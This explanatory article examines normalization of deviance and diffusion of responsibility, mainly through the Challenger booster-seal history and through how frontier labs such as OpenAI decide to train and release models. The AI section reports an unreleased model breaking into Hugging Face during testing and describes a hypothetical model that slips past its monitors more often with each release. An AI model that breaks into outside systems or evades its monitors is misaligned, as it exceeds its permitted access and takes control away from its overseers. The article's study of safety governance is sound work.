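# Normalization of deviance and diffusion of responsibility in AI development

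## What do normalization of deviance and diffusion of responsibility mean?

Normalization of deviance and diffusion of responsibility are two explanations of how organizations full of competent people do dangerous things. Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization officially redefines a departure from its own standard as acceptable, usually after nothing bad has followed. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less duty to act because others could act too. The first idea comes from the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which went ahead although earlier flights had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The second comes from psychologists' experiments on bystanders in emergencies. People now apply both ideas in arguments about frontier labs, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google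 DeepMind among them) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The word "officially" matters in the first definition because Vaughan described a formal process. People often use her phrase more loosely, for any bad habit that spreads, such as nurses skipping a checklist because everyone on the ward skips it. A University of Chicago Press excerpt from her book describes the steps that followed each time engineers found damaged seals, ending with the damage "redefined as an acceptable risk". In this process, someone observes an anomaly, which is a departure from a written expectation, and it is then officially judged tolerable. The next review starts from this new standard, so nobody has to break a rule.

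Each step is easy because no disaster followed the last one, but that is weak evidence that the next step is safe. If every release of a product carried a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe, twenty releases in a row would still go well about two times in three, and by the twentieth hardly anyone would be worried.

A lab that drops a precaution because good tests showed it to be useless has learned something rather than normalized deviance. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial way to distinguish the two by looking at many revisions of a policy. Revisions should follow new safety information if the lab is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance. The test needs a long series because a single revision will often follow both.

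Diffusion of responsibility can occur without any change in a group's standards. Each member may privately think that something is unacceptable but leave it to someone else, perhaps a colleague with more expertise or a committee. One way to tell which problem an organization has would be to ask its people individually. If deviance has become normal, they will say the risk is fine and can produce paperwork to support that. If responsibility has diffused, some will say they were worried but assumed someone else was dealing with it.

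A group does not necessarily become less safe when each member feels less responsible, because more people can raise the alarm. Suppose a lone reviewer would raise it nine times in ten, while each of five reviewers would do so independently with probability p. The chance that at least one of the five raises it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If p is 0.4, that chance is 0.92, slightly better than the lone reviewer's. If p is 0.3, it is 0.83, which is worse. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how far p has to fall before five reviewers are less safe than one. Assuming independence also favors the group, because five people who read the same summary will tend to miss the same thing.

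The remedies can also conflict. An outsider who still holds the old standard is a good remedy for normalization, but adding that person to an already long chain of reviewers could worsen diffusion. The two conditions can reinforce each other. Once an organization has recorded an anomaly as acceptable, anyone who doubts that judgment has to reopen a settled question that a dozen colleagues have already signed off on.

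### Mistake or calculation?

Two conditions account for much of Vaughan's explanation. One is production pressure, which is pressure from schedules, budgets or competitors to keep work moving. Barkett and colleagues describe its main effect as a shift in the burden of proof. Where people who wanted to go ahead once had to show that it was safe, people who want to stop must now show that it is dangerous. With a new technology, showing this can be impossible because the data that would prove the danger do not exist yet.

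Structural secrecy is the loss of risk information through ordinary division of labor, hierarchy and summarizing, without anyone meaning to hide it. For example, an engineer writes a forty-page test report with an important caveat on page 31, a manager summarizes it in one page, and the executive who makes the decision sees only a line in a table, without the caveat.

PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, gives two general causes besides the schedule. One is scattered knowledge, and the other is a culture in which staff explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. The summary uses the phrase "normalization of deviance" only for the second. This makes the engineers sound more careless than they do in Vaughan's account, where they examined the damage after each flight, worked out what had gone wrong and tried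 to fix it.

The rival explanation is amoral calculation, in which decision-makers know the danger and judge it worth the gain. Vaughan expected to find this at NASA, which she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* looked like a typical case of misconduct. The official report had listed production pressures, rule violations and a cover-up. Vaughan has written that this combination pointed to amorally calculating managers. When she read the underlying documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure and that the commission behind the report had misunderstood the language its managers used. She concluded that the accident came from mistake rather than misconduct.

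Calculated wrongdoing and normalization of deviance are hard to tell apart from outside, because both leave evidence of a tight schedule, a known flaw and a decision to proceed. They differ in what the people deciding believed, which affects what could stop them. The threat of a fine changes the calculation for someone weighing the gains against the penalties, but does little to a manager who sincerely thinks the thing is safe. Both can also happen in the same organization, with an executive calculating while many engineers normalize the flaw. Barkett and colleagues call calculation the more comfortable explanation, since it blames the failure on bad people. That may be true, but calling the failure a mistake can also comfort whoever made the decision.

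### Turner, Perrow and Dekker

Vaughan's idea belongs to a longer line of work on disasters, which Barkett and colleagues trace. Barry Turner, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), attributed large accidents to "failures of foresight", in which people overlooked early warnings because of shared beliefs about what was hazardous and how to avoid it. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because one will eventually happen however good the management. Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), described organizations under competitive pressure that move toward the edge of safe operation in small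 steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify.

These accounts partly conflict. If Perrow is right about a technology, even a perfectly run company would still have an accident, and the sensible responses are to redesign the system radically or give it up. In Turner's and Dekker's accounts, companies can do more to prevent accidents, because people can learn to catch warning signs they used to miss. Perrow's theory also relates to diffusion of responsibility. Backups can make a system less safe, partly because they add complexity and partly because workers who know there is a backup may shirk.

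### How a lab decides to train, test and release a model

Research teams at a frontier lab design a model and train it, first on a vast body of text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Safety teams run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and build safeguards against misuse. They also look for misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Security teams protect the model's files from theft and keep test versions inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Product teams prepare the launch, usually with a date in mind. The lab's safety framework is its published set of rules on which risks it tests for and which results require safeguards or a halt.

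Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a detailed example. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens up a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, it must halt further development.

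The decision then runs as follows:

1. Staff put every covered model through automated evaluations before deployment. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything odd that should affect how to read them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior.
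3. For a model over a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, which safeguard meets each route, how well each works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk is left.
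6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

On paper, one person decides here, so responsibility does not diffuse. But the group responsible for weighing the danger only advises. The chief executive or delegate appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's word, cannot "filibuster". An adviser could easily feel that the decision belongs to the executive, and an executive could easily feel that the experts have already dealt with the question. The organization chart doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI does feel that way.

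Even the makeup of the testing staff is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

The process also leaves room for judgment, which could allow normalization of deviance. The group considers test scores when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it weighs all the evidence. That can favor caution. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, the company reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also commits to recording why it finds a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. These records are a decent defense against a shifting standard because later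 teams can check their own reasoning against them.

But another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Most of these safeguards apply to release, and fewer covered training. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company instead announced a rewrite, after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The company paused reinforcement learning for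 about two weeks. It had not been running its new monitoring on the model responsible because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki was describing a mistake rather than a deliberate choice, though he has a stake in how the incident is seen.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full course of action and reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear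 power use, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A lab can accept a danger at any of these stages, including long before the public sees the model.

### Danger that nobody chose

Vaughan's work suggests that an AI catastrophe could begin without anyone knowingly accepting the danger, as a reckless executive or a terrorist would. In one hypothetical case, evaluators record that a model sometimes slips past its monitors in tests. A reviewer points out that the previous model did the same without causing harm. The advisory group reads "consistent with earlier models" and recommends release, and the executive follows the recommendation. The next model slips past its monitors more often, and the reviewers compare it with the last one. The company ends up building and releasing a system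 that might escape control without anyone having agreed to that risk, because the question was never on a meeting's agenda.

Barkett and colleagues argue that labs are vulnerable to this, and that a lab could complete all its safety processes and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes. They acknowledge that resignations by safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies fit normalization but also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also note that people in AI safety are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

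The harder problem is that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to establish what went wrong or push through reforms. Investigators of past disasters could usually do both, and Vaughan could work from an archive that existed because the shuttle had already been lost. The evidence on AI labs has to be gathered before such a failure, from incidents that did limited harm, successive versions of the rules, and the testimony of people who were present when decisions were made.

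## How did NASA come to launch Challenger with seals it knew were being damaged?

The records Vaughan used begin years before the first shuttle flight. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Crews at the launch site joined the booster segments at "field joints", each with a pair of rubber O-rings to hold in the burning gas. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was supposed to seal the joint. Putty shielded both rings from the heat. The original standard allowed no burned rings, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

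In a 1977 test, engineers pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the metal on either side of the joint bent apart. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray then drafted two memos for a superior to sign, one warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either. Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and Thiokol and Marshall had still not finished the test meant to settle the disagreement when Challenger flew.

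Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission. It eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch, deeper than any erosion found in a field joint after later flights. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance of damage the critical decision, because later reviews could build on it. At the time it hardly looked like a decision, since nobody raised the erosion at any level of review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

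### A backup that existed mostly on paper

NASA rated parts by what would happen if they failed. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the shuttle, and "Criticality 1R" if it also had a backup (the R stands for redundancy). In 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, although the engineers who wrote the entry acknowledged in it that they did not know whether the backup, a secondary ring, would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the secondary ring, and that December they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1.

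The joint now broke a program rule that every such system must be able to survive a failure. NASA waived the rule on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two shuttle managers told the commission that NASA granted the waiver so the flight could go ahead. The official who signed it denied that the waiver was connected to the flight.

The new rating changed few minds. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one dependable ring, told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, believed the secondary ring would work unless the dimensions of several parts combined in the worst possible way. The official list did not mention that qualification. For the next three years, people at both organizations kept defending flights by citing a backup that NASA had formally stopped relying on.

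### Five steps, twice

In her book, Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps that the people working on the boosters repeated: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgment of it, a review, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The commission's records make it possible to follow the cycle from one flight to the next. Here it is between flights 41-B and 41-C, in early 1984:

1. Signal of danger. After 41-B landed in February, crews taking the boosters apart found a charred patch about an inch long on a primary ring in a field joint. A ring in a nozzle joint had eroded too.
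2. Official acknowledgment. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record to track the erosion. One Marshall engineer called Thiokol's plans for resolving it "very weak". Another warned that if the putty failed, gas could burn both rings.
3. Review. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed, at roughly three times the pressure of a firing motor.
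4. Official acceptance. On March 30, NASA headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Headquarters also ordered a formal review of the joints, which Thiokol did not complete until August 1985.
5. Launch. Flight 41-C took off on April 6. It came back with another eroded nozzle ring and signs of heat on a ring in a field joint.

The standard had moved from no erosion to 0.090 inch, with 0.005 inch to spare.

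A year later, flight 51-C showed a more serious sign of danger. It launched on January 24, 1985, after a run of freezing nights, with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". Marshall staff recorded burns as bad as any before or worse, and Mulloy urgently ordered a summary of every earlier incident.

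Thiokol's engineers answered on February 8 with their most detailed analysis yet. They wrote that cold had made the leak more likely and that the same thing could happen on the next flight. They concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page version to the next level of review. For the headquarters review on February 21, staff cut it to a one-page chart that left out temperature. The chart justified flying by the short time the rings would be exposed and by redundancy, and cited the review for 41-C. That review had accepted some erosion of a ring that still sealed, but it now served as a precedent for accepting gas getting past a ring. The next shuttle flew on April 12, and nozzle rings in both boosters eroded.

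The physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these reviews in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Officials had noted that the erosion on 51-C went only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The predicted maximum erosion was also unreliable, because it came from a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the measured erosion was twice what the curve gave.

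### The constraint that Mulloy kept waiving

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly double the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but it had eroded too. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until the problem was resolved or shown not to threaten the next flight, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

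Mulloy cited his team's conclusion that the leak check before 51-B's launch had missed a ring that was not seated properly. Crews checked each joint with pressurized air, and at the 100 pounds per square inch used on that nozzle, the putty could hide such a ring. Later checks used 200 pounds, enough to blow through the putty and test the ring itself. But the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the field joints.

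The stronger check also blew holes in the putty, and during ignition these holes could focus jets of hot gas on the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in a field joint, but after the pressure used to check those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights did.

According to Vaughan, this is partly why a burned ring on every flight failed to alarm people in 1985. To make sure the rings were in place, they had chosen a procedure that made erosion more likely, so they took erosion as a sign that they understood the joint. Vaughan calls this a routine signal. She calls other signals mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones, and the cold on 51-C a weak signal, because nobody expected Florida to be that cold again. But the evidence about cold grew stronger within months. In tests that Thiokol reported that June, a squeezed ring at 100°F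 kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if a field joint failed as the nozzle had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. Thiokol set up a task force. By October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, had written a memo that began "HELP!" and reported that other departments were obstructing the task force. Vaughan said in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that people had begun working on the problem but "they really weren't rushing". Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

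In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system while work on a fix continued. The engineer who drafted the request said he did so "because I was asked to do it". On January 23, 1986, staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy later called this a clerical error. The constraint did not come up as an open item in the review for Challenger, which flew without a recorded waiver of it.

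### The teleconference of January 27

High winds stopped a launch attempt on January 27, and NASA rescheduled for the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together on the afternoon of the 27th, and by 8:45 p.m. they were presenting charts by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Vaughan counts 34 people on the call.

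According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly worried that cold could make the primary ring seal too slowly. For the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, engineers expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary did not. After that, the joint opened and the secondary was less likely to seal. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves into a gap more slowly, so a chilled primary ring might still not have sealed when the secondary could no longer help. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

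This limit was easy to attack because it was only the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, not one derived from a theory of the joint. That flight had produced the worst leak yet in a field joint. Mulloy replied that a test motor had fired at 40°F and that rings had sealed in gas tests at 30°F. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing, the night before a launch, a new launch rule that might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. The tests Mulloy cited were weaker evidence than they seemed, because technicians had smoothed the putty in the test motors, which nobody could do on a flight motor, and the gas tests did not use a real joint.

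Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster program manager, at first stood by his engineers. Then he asked for five minutes off the line, which became thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. They relied partly on a test in which a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it had still sealed. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching.

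Lund later explained the change by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally the contractor had to defend its claim that the hardware was ready. While questioning Boisjoly, Feynman showed why the reversed burden of proof was almost impossible to meet. Rings had survived before, so any proof that they must fail would have been wrong. A one-in-ten chance of failure is reason enough not to launch, but nobody can prove that the next launch will fail.

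When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with the NASA managers in the room and said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and his boss telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the rings. Mulloy defended the omission by saying that the issue violated no launch rule and that managers at his level had resolved it. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

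Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine, and the commission put the joint's temperature at 31°F. The commission concluded that a joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before that morning, and people at NASA treated this record as evidence of safety. If every flight has the same chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴, which falls to 5% when p is 11.7%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 12%.

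Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence for either figure, since a run that long had a 99.98% chance of happening if the managers were right and a 78.6% chance if the engineers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up favoring the managers' by odds of only about 1.3 to 1, or 56% confidence. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would have taken about 300 safe flights. The loss of the 25th flight made the odds nearly 800 to 1 in favor of the engineers' figure.

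NASA had better evidence of the risk than a count of successful flights. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature solid rocket, and that with great care NASA might get below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. The burned rings also pointed to a high risk. If disasters were as rare as managers believed, near misses should have been rare too, but by 1985 inspectors were finding damage after almost every flight.

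The calculation also depends on all flights being equally risky. That assumption made the record look more relevant on January 27 than it was, because none of the 24 flights had launched with joints colder than 53°F.

### The flights missing from the plot

The people on the call looked at temperature only for the seven flights on which heat had damaged a field joint. The coldest of these flights had three damaged rings, the warmest had two, and each of the others had one, so a plot of damage against temperature forms a rough U. People took this to mean that the flight history showed no effect of temperature.

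They had left out the 16 flights that came back with undamaged field joints because they thought these contributed nothing. All 16 had launched at 66°F or warmer. With them included, damage occurred on all four flights at 63°F or colder and on three of the 19 warmer ones. (The commission counted 20 warmer flights, including one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) A plot of damaged flights alone can show how bad the damage was at each temperature, but not how often it happened. If seven of the 23 flights had suffered damage at random, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest was 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against chance, because the dividing line between colder and warmer flights comes from looking at the data first.

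Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analyzed the 23 flights more fully in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with some condition, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They combined this result with estimates of how damage could lead to a full failure, and calculated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic leak. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut their estimate to about 2%. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the paper's introduction and both plots for statistics students.

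These figures depend on extrapolating a curve to 22 degrees below the coldest flight. In 1988 the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit had worked through a similar calculation, purely as an illustration, in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It also found that temperature had a clear effect. Its best estimate was that each primary ring had a 95% chance of eroding at 31°F, with a plausible range of 50% to 100%. Nobody had the data to say how often a secondary ring would then fail, so the committee assumed one time in four and put the chance of losing a field joint on the mission at 1% to 12%.

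Boisjoly was right that he could not quantify the risk, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to wait. Even if the risk was 13%, Challenger would probably have returned safely. NASA could then have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time somebody worried about the cold.

### Pressure or conformity?

The Rogers Commission blamed the launch on pressure and a flawed process. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It criticized Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to higher management. The commission thought the people with final authority would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that managers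 knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

Vaughan argues that the launch was a mistake, noting that managers could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. The engineers who protested on January 27 had themselves recommended flying in review after review. She found that some engineers favored launching, though the commission called only opponents to testify, and that all but two of the engineers thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone. In her account, people conformed to NASA's engineering culture and its bureaucracy. Engineers were expected to support their arguments with numbers, but Boisjoly had photographs and a physical intuition. People who had followed every procedure the bureaucracy required felt that they had done everything possible for safety.

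Vaughan writes that NASA's managers followed every launch decision rule, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's report. The commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and that Aldrich's office apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan may have meant a narrower set of rules. Later critics have challenged other parts of her reading.

The two accounts partly agree, because the commission also concluded that NASA accepted growing risk because it had "got away with it last time". Feynman found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the shuttle's main engines, which is evidence against blaming the booster managers alone. NASA had apparently started from the aviation rule that a cracked turbine blade was a failure. When cracks kept appearing, it came to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine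 had failed.

Poor communication doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because NASA kept flying after headquarters was told about the seals. On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history of erosion to headquarters, called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", and recommended that NASA keep flying while they worked on it. The commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch, but NASA launched again eight days after it. The briefing came before the engineers objected to launching Challenger on January 27, 1986, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about their 53°F limit. That may be true, but he said so after the disaster, when it was hard to give any other answer.

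## How well does normalization of deviance explain disasters?

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier flights. NASA originally treated this as an in-flight anomaly, but staff downgraded it to an "action item" after the foam kept coming off without disaster. A few months later, a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle during re-entry. Columbia fits Vaughan's account about as well as Challenger does, but a second case from the same agency is weak evidence about other organizations. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) summarize the Columbia case in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* and look for the same pattern in other industries.

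In February 2021 the reviewers searched four academic databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and variants of these phrases, and found 147 papers. They excluded papers on biology, papers on industries with little physical danger, 20 papers whose full text they could not get, and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Of the 33 papers left, 14 were about healthcare and nine about oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power and similar industries. The other ten covered rail, aviation, firefighting, food processing and industry in general. Only three papers were about rail, two about aviation and one about nuclear power.

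Nejc Sedlar, the review's first author, extracted and coded passages about normalization of deviance. The team then merged 25 codes into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and the absence of bad consequences. These themes summarize what people who write about normalization of deviance think causes it. The review did not measure how often organizations normalize deviance, or whether accidents are more common in those that do.

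Much of that writing was argument, and the review lists 13 of the papers as conceptual. It counts 21 papers that used secondary data and 13 others, seven of them case studies, though that adds up to 34 papers rather than 33. The reviewers did not grade the papers' quality because, they said, the usual tools do not suit conceptual work. They call their own model preliminary and untested. Its central element, a growing tolerance of risk, appeared in only 16 of the 33 papers and in three of the 14 on healthcare.

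The search terms are a bigger problem, because a paper could get into the review only if it used one of the phrases. An investigator who traced an accident to fraud, or to a failure nobody could have foreseen, would have had no reason to use those phrases, so the review could hardly have found an industry where the idea fails. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as finding "consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined", but it would be fairer to say that some writers in every sector found the idea useful.

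Sedlar and colleagues also use a looser definition than Vaughan's, in which people lose their sense of danger as they repeat a shortcut without harm. There is decent evidence that this happens. In one study from the review, researchers who watched and interviewed railway workers found that drivers had come to read signals in ways that let trains move faster. On some journeys drivers were never clear of caution signals. Other papers describe clinicians who disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken, to free the operating room, and firefighters who skip safety checks. But in most of these examples nobody officially changed a standard, so they are better evidence that people get used to danger than that organizations come to approve it.

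Dillon and colleagues came closest to a count, by charting the anomalies reported on each space shuttle mission. Reports declined in the years before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and the researchers thought staff had stopped reporting problems that had become familiar. But reports would also decline if engineers were fixing the problems, and the chart can't show which explanation is right.

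### Looking only at disasters

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases (Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019) because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Investigators rarely study an organization this closely if it has had no accident. Suppose that 1,000 organizations run dangerous projects, that ten have a disaster, and that nine of those ten had normalized deviance. If half of the other 990 had also normalized deviance, then 1.8% of the organizations that normalized it had a disaster, against 0.2% of those that didn't. But if 891 of the 990 had normalized it, the rate would be 1% in both groups, and normalization would not help predict disasters. Nobody knows which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth.

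In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls finding the words "acceptable risk" and "acceptable anomalies" in NASA's charts for other shuttle components, throughout the program. More than 700 parts had the same official failure category as the boosters. NASA was therefore accepting known flaws all over the vehicle, and most of them never destroyed a shuttle. This gives some reason for concern about how well normalization of deviance explains disasters.

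Barkett and colleagues reply that their cases establish how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. That is a reasonable defense of a claim about causes. When a reviewer cites the last acceptance to justify the next one, the document is evidence of how that decision came about, even if it is the only case anyone has studied, but it does not justify a forecast. To get the missing comparison in hospitals, *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* (2026) suggests that investigators use electronic medical records to find out how common a "deviation" is on ordinary days before they blame it for an accident.

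Hindsight bias adds to the problem. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* observes that people always seem to find early warning signals after a major accident. Someone who knows how Challenger ended will pick out the burned O-rings from hundreds of other accepted flaws. Vaughan tried to avoid this by working from records that NASA staff had written before the accident, in an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She asked what each signal had meant to them at the time. But she also relied on 160 interviews that government investigators conducted after the accident, and hindsight could have influenced those.

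Vaughan's correction may sometimes go too far. She argues that NASA managers did not read the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo as a strong warning, because it was a routine category in their tracking system. She adds that Boisjoly was only stating the known consequence of a failure. But Boisjoly also wrote that it was a "jump ball" whether a damaged joint would hold. That was a judgment about how likely the failure was, which a category describing only consequences could not convey.

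Some disasters happen without clear warning. The sociologist John Downer uses the term "epistemic accidents" for those that happen because engineers held a belief that was false but reasonable given the evidence they had. In 1988, for example, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost part of its roof when small fatigue cracks joined into a tear that its designers had expected the structure to stop. If many accidents are like this, paying closer attention to anomalies will prevent fewer of them than Vaughan's readers might hope. Challenger is a mixed case, because Thiokol's engineers began with a false belief about how the joint would move under pressure, but by January 1986 they had been finding burned O-rings for four years.

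### Whose standard counts?

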